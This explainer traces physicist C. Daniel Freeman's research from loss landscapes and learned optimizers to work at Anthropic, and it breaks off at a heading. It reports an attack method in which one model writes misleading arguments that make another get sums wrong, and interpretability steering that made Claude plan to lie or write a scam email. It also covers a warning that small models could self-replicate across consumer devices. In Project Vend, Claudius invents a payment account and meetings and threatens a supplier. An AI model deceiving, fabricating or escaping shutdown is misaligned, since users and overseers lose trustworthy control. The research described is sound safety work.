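# C. Daniel Freeman's research at Anthropic, from dictionary learning to Project Vend

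## Who is C. Daniel Freeman, and what did his early research ask about training neural networks?

C. Daniel Freeman is a physicist turned machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He works on its Frontier Red Team, which tests what those models can do and what risks may follow. With many others, he co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the concepts inside a Claude model. He also worked on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop. Roboticists are more likely to know Brax, a physics simulator he built with colleagues at Google. Some of his papers list him as Daniel Freeman, a name he shares with an Oxford psychologist.

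Freeman has bachelor's degrees in physics and mathematics from Texas A&M University and a PhD in physics from the University of California, Berkeley. At Berkeley he was a research assistant under Birgitta Whaley, whose group studies quantum information and the quantum dynamics of atoms, molecules and nanomaterials, according to CITRIS's page *Birgitta Whaley*. He worked at Google from January 2018 to October 2023, first in research-training posts and then as a software engineer, and joined Anthropic in November 2023. The dates and the link to Whaley come from The Org, a site of staff profiles. The affiliations on his papers are consistent with this history.

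Four papers cover most of the questions he studied from 2016 to 2022. They all concern how far gradient descent can improve a network and what to do when the gradient doesn't help.

### Loss, gradient and policy

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a researcher chooses a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter increases. If raising one parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that parameter is 2, and the parameter should be lowered. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. People usually choose it by hand, and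 a bad choice can ruin the training run.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good outcomes. It suits tasks like teaching a robot to walk, where nobody can write down the right torque for every joint at every instant, but the distance the robot walks is easy to measure. The training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent or robot observes into its next action.

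### Are the good solutions connected?

Gradient descent uses only local information, so in principle it could get stuck in a local minimum with a loss far above the best available. Large networks rarely have this problem in practice, and in 2016 it was not obvious why. Freeman and Bruna (2016) investigated the question in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*. Freeman, the first author, was still in Berkeley's physics department on a National Science Foundation fellowship, and Joan Bruna was at New York University's Courant Institute.

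They looked at the set of all parameter settings whose loss is at or below some chosen level. The set is connected if continuous changes to the parameters can lead from any setting in it to any other without the loss going above that level. If the set is connected at every level, there are no bad dips. To see why, suppose setting A is at the bottom of a dip and setting B has a lower loss. Both belong to the set at A's level, so if that set is connected, a path runs from A to B without the loss rising above A's level. But A is at the bottom of a dip, so every small step away from it raises the loss, and no such path can exist. The converse does not hold, because separate dips of equal depth can disconnect the set without being bad.

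For linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, Freeman and Bruna proved that the sets are connected at every level and for any depth, provided the inner layers are wide enough. Earlier work had already ruled out bad dips in linear networks, but Freeman and Bruna's proof was more direct. For two-layer networks, it also covered the case with a penalty on large weights.

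Real networks are not linear. A half-rectified network, now more often called a ReLU network, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero between layers. With this step, the result for linear networks can fail. Freeman and Bruna's counterexample has two hidden units and two tight clusters of data, with one unit handling each cluster. Swapping the units doesn't change the network's error. But any continuous path from the first arrangement to the swapped one must pass through a point where the two units' weights line up, and the error there is at least 1/2, no matter how close to zero it is at both ends.

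They proved only a weaker version, for networks with one hidden layer. Any two solutions with loss at most λ can be connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and a small quantity ε, which shrinks as the hidden layer widens. Intuitively, a wide layer contains many units pointing in nearly the same direction, and among these near-duplicates the network behaves almost linearly.

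However, the theorem only guarantees that ε shrinks slowly as the network grows. With m hidden units and n inputs, ε falls like m^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2^n times as many units. That is four times as many for two inputs, but 2^784 times as many for a 28-by-28-pixel image, which is impossible in practice. The theorem also concerns the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, whereas real training uses a finite sample. Freeman and Bruna call this gap a big limitation. The evidence about real networks therefore comes from their experiments.

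For those they wrote a path-finding algorithm, Dynamic String Sampling:

1. Train two networks from different random starts until both reach a target loss.
2. Check the loss along the straight line between them in parameter space.
3. If it goes above the target, take the worst point on the line (or the midpoint), train a new network from there down to the target, and insert it between the two like a bead on a string.
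4. Repeat on each new segment until the whole string stays below the target.

The length of the finished string divided by the straight-line distance between its ends measures how crooked the landscape is, and equals 1 for a perfect bowl. Freeman and Bruna ran the algorithm on curve fitting, two image-recognition tasks and next-word prediction, and connected the trained networks every time, except in a counterexample they had constructed. The strings got longer and needed more beads as the target loss fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the landscape was already far from a bowl at a modest 80% accuracy. The method can only confirm a connection, since a failed search may just mean the algorithm didn't run for long enough.

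### Prediction without training to predict

By 2019 Freeman was working on agents at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Many agents have a world model, an internal model that predicts what they will observe after each action. Researchers normally train such a model with a loss that penalises wrong predictions. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) asked whether that loss is needed. They pointed out that brains got their models of the world from evolution, which selected for survival. The paper, with Freeman again as first author, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

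They hid the real observation from the agent at most time steps. At each step, the policy receives the real observation with some probability p, the "peek probability". Otherwise it receives the output of a second network, computed from the previous observation (which may itself have been generated) and the last action. The input doesn't indicate which kind it is. The reward depends only on what happens in the real environment, and one training process adjusts both networks to increase it. Nothing in the objective rewards prediction directly, so if the second network learns to predict, it does so because predictions help the policy earn more reward.

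The main experiment was the swing-up cart-pole, in which a cart on a track must swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Agents that saw only 10% of the frames still solved it, and at 5% they solved it about half the time. This didn't prove that the second network had learned anything resembling physics, so Freeman and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside the learned model and then moved that policy to the real cart-pole. When the model had been trained with a peek probability of roughly 3 to 5%, some of these policies could swing the real pole up and hold it for a while before it fell. The transfer failed at high peek probabilities because an agent that sees nearly every frame can do the task without a model, so training doesn't produce one.

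The models made odd errors. In one, the pole came to rest at a slant. Freeman and colleagues argue that an agent can easily balance the pole near the top with an occasional real observation, so it needed good predictions only for the swing-up. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right. In a car-racing game, agents could still drive with 70% of the frames hidden.

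On the cart-pole transfer test, the emergent model beat a conventionally trained predictor of the same size, but the advantage disappeared once the conventional predictor was ten times wider. The paper therefore supports the claim that prediction can arise as a by-product more strongly than it supports building world models this way.

### When gradients explode

Both networks in the cart-pole experiment learned by a population method, which tries many slightly different parameter settings and shifts towards the ones that score well. This method needs no gradient through the environment. By 2021, however, researchers were increasingly building physics engines, molecular simulations and other systems that a computer could differentiate through. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explained why differentiating through these systems often goes wrong. Luke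 Metz and Freeman are listed first, as equal contributors, followed by two other authors.

The trouble is multiplication. A simulation computes each state from the one before, so the effect of an early change on a late state is a product with one factor for every step in between:

∂s₃/∂s₀ = ∂s₃/∂s₂ × ∂s₂/∂s₁ × ∂s₁/∂s₀

A modest difference in how much each step multiplies the derivative can make the gradient enormous or nearly zero. Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step multiplies the derivative by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, while a factor of 0.9 multiplies it by about 0.00003.

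In a real system the state is a list of numbers, so each factor is a matrix (the Jacobian). Its eigenvalues, the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks along particular directions, take the place of the 1.1 and the 0.9. By the paper's test, gradients can be expected to explode if the largest eigenvalues are typically above 1 in magnitude, and are probably usable if those eigenvalues stay at or below 1. Metz and colleagues checked this on Ant, a four-legged robot in Brax. With ordinary random starting weights for the policy, many eigenvalues were above 1 and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. When the same weights were shrunk to a hundredth, the eigenvalues sat close to 1 and the gradient stayed under control.

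Each of these exploding gradients is the correct derivative of one particular run, but in a chaotic system a single run is a poor guide. When Metz and colleagues averaged the Ant's loss over many random seeds, the curve was smooth and sloped gently, while the gradients of individual runs varied wildly around that slope. Averaging more runs reduces the error only with the square root of their number, which is far too slow to offset exponential growth in the gradients.

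They reviewed many remedies and tried several on the Ant. One is to choose a better-behaved system. This works for language models, because any architecture that performs well is acceptable, but not for a physicist who needs to model the actual physics. Another is truncation, which cuts the chain of derivatives at regular intervals. On a 400-step task, training with the full gradient failed completely despite an extensive search for good settings. With very short intervals, the Ant learned to lunge a little way and stop. It learned to walk only with a narrow range of longer intervals. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, didn't work at any setting they tried.

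Their preferred remedy was to ignore the derivatives and estimate the slope by changing the parameters at random, rerunning the system, and measuring how the results change. These "black-box" estimates get worse as the number of parameters grows, but chaos doesn't make them grow uncontrollably. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily beat every Ant policy they had trained with gradients.

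Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was already known; climate modellers had met it some twenty years earlier. A recent review, *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), credits them with stating it most clearly, and an earlier group, Parmas and colleagues, with spotting the effect in robot control in 2018. The problem persists. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that in tests on a humanoid robot, exploding gradients halted every run of SHAC, an earlier method that trains policies on simulator gradients. In one update, a single sample out of 131,072 had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median. Clipping the batch as a whole doesn't fix this, because scaling down that gradient shrinks all the others to almost nothing.

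### An optimizer that is itself a neural network

One of the chaotic systems in the 2021 paper was a learned optimizer, a neural network that updates another network's parameters in place of a hand-designed rule. Freeman had worked on these with Metz since at least 2019, when they co-wrote a paper on why such optimizers are hard to train, according to ML Anthology. The largest attempt to build one was *VeLO*, short for "versatile learned optimizer" (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). Freeman is third of its eleven authors, and the contributions note credits him with work on the design and infrastructure, the reinforcement-learning experiments, and some of the writing.

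Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. VeLO instead subtracts the output of a small network that takes in the gradient, its recent history, the current loss and the fraction of training already done. This network runs on every parameter at every step, so it has to be tiny, with two hidden layers of four units each. A larger network, which runs once for each block of parameters, generates the tiny network's weights.

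The optimizer itself also has to be trained, a process called meta-training. The current version of VeLO trains a model on some task, such as a small image classifier, from start to finish. Slightly altered versions of VeLO do the same, and comparing the final losses gives an estimate of which changes lower the loss. VeLO is then adjusted to match. This is the black-box approach again, used because differentiating through a whole training run is too unstable, as the 2021 paper explained. Every estimate requires complete training runs, over a huge variety of tasks. Meta-training used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) over roughly four weeks.

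Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam, the standard hand-designed optimizer, on all 83 fairly small tasks in the team's own benchmark, even though the team had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half the tasks, and more than sixteen times as many on 14% of them.

The paper reports that VeLO fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps, and that it was unstable on an 8-billion-parameter language model. One of the clearest failures came from Freeman's own experiments with reinforcement learning, which was not part of VeLO's meta-training. Under PPO, the Brax Ant learned to walk less well with VeLO than with Adam. Under a second training method, it learned only to stand still with VeLO.

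A year later Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on four workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group, against five standard optimizers at default settings. They scored each optimizer on how quickly, by the clock, it reached a target, with 1 meaning fastest on every workload. The leading four came out like this:

| Optimizer | Speed on training data | Speed on held-out data |
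|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The first column counts against the fast training that VeLO's developers advertised. Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user must specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and this number is in effect a setting to tune, because understating it by a quarter let VeLO hit the training target on one workload but made it miss on another.

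VeLO does better in the second column, where it ranks first. Rezk and colleagues suspect this is accidental, because several of the workloads reward stopping early and VeLO is slow enough per step to get that benefit automatically. They may well be right, though four workloads are limited evidence. The critique most weakens the economic case for VeLO. Spending four thousand TPU-months on it is justified only if it speeds up a great deal of other people's training, which requires it to perform best on tasks its makers didn't choose.

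VeLO did not catch on. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attributed the limited use of learned optimizers to the compute needed for meta-training and to poor results on unfamiliar tasks, and tried to fix both. Their 2025 predecessor, Celo, had cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours but lost some of VeLO's performance. Celo2 was meta-trained in 4.5 GPU-hours, using only the classification of 8-by-8-pixel images, compared with nearly three million chip-hours for VeLO. It then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and did better on that task than VeLO and a tuned version of Adam. It did this partly by giving up VeLO's most attractive promise, that users would not have to set a learning rate. Celo2 learns only the shape of each update, and the user sets the learning rate by hand.

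Other learned optimizers from 2026 are also small and need little compute. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that was meta-trained on runs of 160 steps but worked on language-model runs of 100,000 steps. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) improved Celo2 by restarting its practice runs from the points where they tended to go wrong, and by having it imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first. The improved optimizer beat both Adam's tuned variant and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters.

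Metz and colleagues ended the VeLO paper by predicting that learned algorithms would replace the hand-designed parts of the whole training pipeline. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimizers as the dominant choice in practice. In their tests, the hand-designed optimizer Muon performed best on the largest language model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

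## How did he come to safety research, and what did "Scaling Monosemanticity" find inside Claude?

*Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, subtitled "What do I need to say so you agree 2+2=5?", came out in November 2023, the month after Freeman left Google, where he had led the work. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tested whether misleading text could make leading language models get simple sums wrong, and whether further training could prevent it. Freeman is first author, and the contributions note lists him among four people who worked on the conception, infrastructure, experiments and writing.

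### Why sums?

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. It is hard to study because nobody can fully define good behaviour, and people disagree about parts of it. Freeman and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task where good behaviour just means giving the right answer. A sum is easy to check, but there are endless ways to phrase a misleading argument about it. They saw the same imbalance in alignment generally.

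In their setup, one language model (the attacker) writes a misleading argument, which is placed before the sum in the question. A second model (the defender) answers. If the answer is wrong in the intended way, the researchers keep the argument. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The method doesn't need access to the defender's parameters, and it produces readable English, whereas attacks built from a model's gradients often look like noise.

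Every model they tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, made mistakes on one-digit addition. Getting a model to give a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer. Larger PaLM 2 models did not seem to resist the attacks better. GPT-4 wrote the most effective attacks, and the Claude models were the hardest to fool. These are all 2023 models, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models.

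Freeman and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a version of PaLM 2 against the attacks, penalising wrong answers. When a prompt repeated a false statement about the sum, the original model favoured the false answer almost immediately, while the trained one did so only after the statement had appeared thousands of times. Training also weakened most of the hand-written attacks, even though the model had not seen attacks of those kinds.

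It did not fix the problem, though. One hand-written attack, based on philosophical argument, worked as well as before, and small changes to the wording at the end of the question could undo the protection. Increasing the training set from 500 examples to 30,000 made no appreciable difference to accuracy on new attacks. Training for more than about 1,000 steps made the model lose much of its ability to copy short strings from examples, and its scores on two unrelated tasks fell sharply.

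They also tried having a second model revise the answer according to a short list of written rules. With this revision, a model without the special training performed almost as well as the specially trained one. The reviser was the larger PaLM 2-L, so some of the gain may come from its own ability. Revision made the specially trained model worse, and Freeman and colleagues listed the reason as an open question.

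### The move to Anthropic

It is unclear why Freeman moved to Anthropic, also in November 2023. A web search found no interview, personal site or social media post in which he gives a reason, and no general statement on AI safety under his name alone.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expected such a program to spread slowly, doubling over days, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch it off. The warning is signed "Daniel Freeman" and comes from the Frontier Red Team, so this is very probably the same person.

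In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when chaining them together. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole chain in simplified tests. The "months" in the warning depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate, which would let them catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

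The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports objections that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the experiments did not show self-replication. Zhou and Freeman themselves call their evaluations simplified, and they say the danger may come soon. The critics are right that no small model has yet carried out the whole process, but that doesn't refute their forecast.

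### Why single neurons are hard to read

Freeman had been at Anthropic for about six months when the company published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its best-known study of what goes on inside a language model. In it, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for recognisable concepts in the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which are the model's activity. Each number comes from one neuron. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so looking for the text that makes its number large is usually a poor way to interpret the activity.

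The leading explanation is superposition. If a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, it can store far more concepts than it has neurons. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, but thousands of dimensions have room for a vast number that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, the concepts interfere with each other a little. Templeton and colleagues found the idea useful but said it had not been tested much.

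"Scaling Monosemanticity" compares features with individual neurons, and the results support looking for directions. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each explanation to predict when the feature or neuron would be active. Its predictions were much better for the features.

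### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning describes the model's activity as a sum of a few items, called features, drawn from a large learned list. A sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers, learns the list.

The first layer, the encoder, takes the activity x and calculates how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here wᵢ and aᵢ are learned numbers. ReLU, the step that zeroes negative numbers, allows most features to be completely inactive. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activity from the features:

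x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, b is a fixed offset, and F is the number of features in the dictionary. Training lowers a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the network could avoid it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very large.

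For a small example, let the activity be two numbers, x = (3, 4), with b = 0 and λ = 0.1. The dictionary has three directions of length 1:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as either 3d₁ + 4d₂, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, or 5d₃, with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second has the lower loss, so training favours one active feature over two.

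The same example shows a known flaw called shrinkage, which makes the autoencoder underestimate how active features are. If f₃ drops from 5 to 4.95, the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the total loss falls even though the reconstruction is less accurate. Templeton and colleagues believed shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

Nobody tells the autoencoder what any feature should mean. People, or another language model, work that out afterwards from the text that activates it.

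### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The team studied one place in the model, the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream is a running total to which every layer adds its output. It is cheaper to work with than the layers' internal neurons, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries, and many features in the larger ones turned out to be dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

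| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Still in use, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, yet the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The features were often more abstract than words. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, in more than one programming language. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

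### Turning features up and down

A feature that is active whenever the bridge comes up might still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Templeton and colleagues used a technique called steering, in which they fixed a feature at an artificial level and observed the model's output. At every token, they split the activity into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed the one feature in the reconstruction, added the error back, and let the later layers run as usual.

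When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the code-error feature made Claude invent an error message for a program that worked. Setting the same feature well below zero made it give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. These results are good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour in ways that match their labels, though they usually required levels outside the normal range. At around a hundred times the normal maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated over and over.

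### Deception, flattery and dangerous content

Freeman is nineteenth of 26 authors on "Scaling Monosemanticity." According to its contributions note, he was one of eight people who found the features that might matter for safety, while others built the autoencoders, led the steering experiments and wrote the section on those features.

The team had millions of features to search, so they mostly used prompts to find relevant ones. They gave the model text about a topic, noted which features were active, and removed those that were also active on unrelated text. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

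The search turned up features for lying, seizing power, biding one's time, security holes in code, and biological weapons. Several changed the model's behaviour when turned up:

- With a secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.
- A feature for sycophantic praise, also at five times its maximum, made it congratulate a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Normally it pointed out that the saying was old.
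- A feature for scam emails, at ten times its maximum, made it write one that it would otherwise have refused to write.

Steering could also make the model more honest. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed it had, though a model of this design can't do that. Turning up a feature for inner conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also made it reveal the word.

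Templeton and colleagues warned repeatedly against reading too much into this. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and the human writing used to train the model includes many stories of betrayal and killer robots. Some features about dangerous AI became active when people asked Claude about itself, but this doesn't show that it has malicious goals. Claude might use such a feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless. They also said the work had shown that many of the features could plausibly be useful for safety, but not that any of them were.

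### How much did the dictionaries miss?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated from the pattern across the three dictionaries that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

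"Scaling Monosemanticity" offers the partial reply that a combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That is fair, but it makes the dictionary harder to use as a safety check, because someone looking for a dangerous concept would have to know which combination to look for.

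It is also unclear what a complete list of features would be. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and the method gives no way to tell which number is right. The researchers want features that people can understand and that reflect what the model really computes, but they had no direct measure of that. The loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Another approach is to test on a model where the right answers are known. Robert Aizi, whom Templeton and colleagues cite, did this in 2024 with a model trained on the board game Othello, and sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features describing the board.

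### Are features useful, and what came next?

Simpler tools may do the same job. A researcher who wants to detect deception can collect honest and deceptive examples and find the direction that separates them, without first learning millions of features. Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven concepts, using only a handful of examples for each. The simple directions steered the model about as well as features in two cases and failed in the other five. But the comparison favoured features, because the team had picked concepts for which feature steering already worked. They acknowledged that with more examples the simpler approach might do as well or better.

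The objection grew stronger in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple directions fitted to labelled examples beat sparse-autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team also made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Templeton and colleagues had already given the best reply, which is that labelled examples help only when researchers know what to look for. They had not expected a feature for inner conflict to matter when Claude claimed to forget a word. Their reply is a good reason to explore a model with dictionaries, but it does little to justify using them as everyday detectors.

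A list of features also doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. The team began to address this in the 2024 study. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each feature contributed to the answer, Sacramento. The top five were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so ranking features by activity alone would have made it easy to miss. The team admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method showed no interesting steps.

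Anthropic took up this problem in its circuit tracing work, published in March 2025. The method still used sparse features but replaced the sparse autoencoder with a related network, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the model's layers compute. Each of its features can contribute to several later layers. This helps when a model spreads a single feature over many layers, a difficulty the 2024 team had called fundamental. The method produces a graph of how features influence one another as the model works toward an answer. Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

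Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, depart further from the original design. They replace the sparse autoencoder's list of active features with a description in ordinary language. A description is easier to read than 300 numbered features, but it can be fluent and still wrong, so researchers still have to check it against what the model does.

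## What happened when Claude ran a shop, and what was Freeman's part in it?

Project Vend was an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Frontier Red Team, where Freeman works, set it up with an outside company called Andon Labs, and the shop was open by March 2025.

Freeman's exact role in the project is unknown. Anthropic published two reports on it, and neither names him or lists who did what. But he appears with Kevin Troy, also of Anthropic, in a video that the company released with the second report on 18 December 2025.

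### Why a vending machine?

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points before someone else does. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, led by Logan Graham, studies what the most capable models mean for national security. Anthropic lists the team's subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. According to the news digest 1440, the team had about 15 researchers when Fortune profiled it. Project Vend falls under autonomous systems, as does Project Fetch, a later test with a robot dog.

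Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who met at school in Sweden, founded Andon Labs. They began by testing models for dangerous capabilities on Anthropic's behalf, according to *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave. They then wanted to test publicly how well an agent could run the simplest business they could think of.

The test they built, Vending-Bench, has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. When they started on it in late 2024, models could barely carry out a series of actions. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) recounts that Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. The cause was a $2 daily charge for the machine, according to Latent Space. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline.

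Andon is interested in vending machines because an AI that can earn money without supervision could spend it on goals that nobody approved. Anthropic shares that concern and also has a commercial interest, because a model is worth much more to a business if it can work for days or weeks without help.

Working for weeks is harder for a model than doing the same small tasks one at a time. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is too small to hold a month of orders and messages, so it has to write notes and consult them later. A forgotten promise or an invented bank detail can affect every later sale.

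### Phase one: a fridge and an iPad

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, came out in June 2025 and covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, started with some money, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

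Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, which it could change at the checkout. It could also search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Andon's staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. Claudius had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but its messages went to Andon, which posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

Claudius did some of this well. When asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It started a pre-order service for unusual items after an employee suggested one. Staff tried from the start to get it to misbehave, but it refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

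It was much worse at making money:

- An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It raised a price because of high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
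- For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.
- It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

One employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. These sales cut its net worth by 17% on a single day in April, according to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*

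Discounts steadily hurt the shop's profits. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, which lowered the price for almost every customer because nearly all of them worked at Anthropic. A 25% discount wipes out the profit on anything marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

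Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected better tools, stricter prompts and stronger models to fix most of the failures. It blamed the generosity partly on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which is a plausible explanation for the discounts but doesn't obviously explain the invented Venmo account.

### The blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. According to Lewis-Kraus, it also claimed to have phoned Andon's main office, and Backlund had to explain that Andon didn't have one.

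On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

The date, April 1, gave Claudius a way to explain why it had believed it was human. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, at which someone told it that the belief was an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed this explanation on to the staff and went back to running the shop.

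Anthropic does not know what set this off. It acknowledges that parts of the set-up were deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack. Nobody reran the episode with that detail corrected, so the deception is only one possible cause.

### "Poorly calibrated"

Anthropic's video covers the blazer story and then what the team had misjudged. Freeman said the team had been "poorly calibrated to how bad the agents were at spotting what was weird". The quote appears in the transcript that Learning Library published as *When AI Runs a Vending Business*. The transcript does not label its speakers, so it cannot confirm that Freeman said this.

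Being well calibrated means having expectations that match what happens. The remark is therefore partly about the researchers, who had expected the agents to notice odd situations more often than they did. The practical lesson, given in the next line of the video, is that an agent is easier to keep in its role if it can recognise when something falls outside its normal work.

In the same video, an Anthropic employee describes persuading Claudius that they were the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a discount code for their followers. When someone mentioned the code after an expensive purchase, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube, and other staff began claiming to be influencers too. A human shopkeeper might have believed the first claim but would probably have become suspicious as more staff made it. Freeman's 2023 work on arithmetic showed a similar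 weakness, in which a misleading paragraph could make a model get a simple sum wrong.

### Phase two: a boss, a colleague and a checklist

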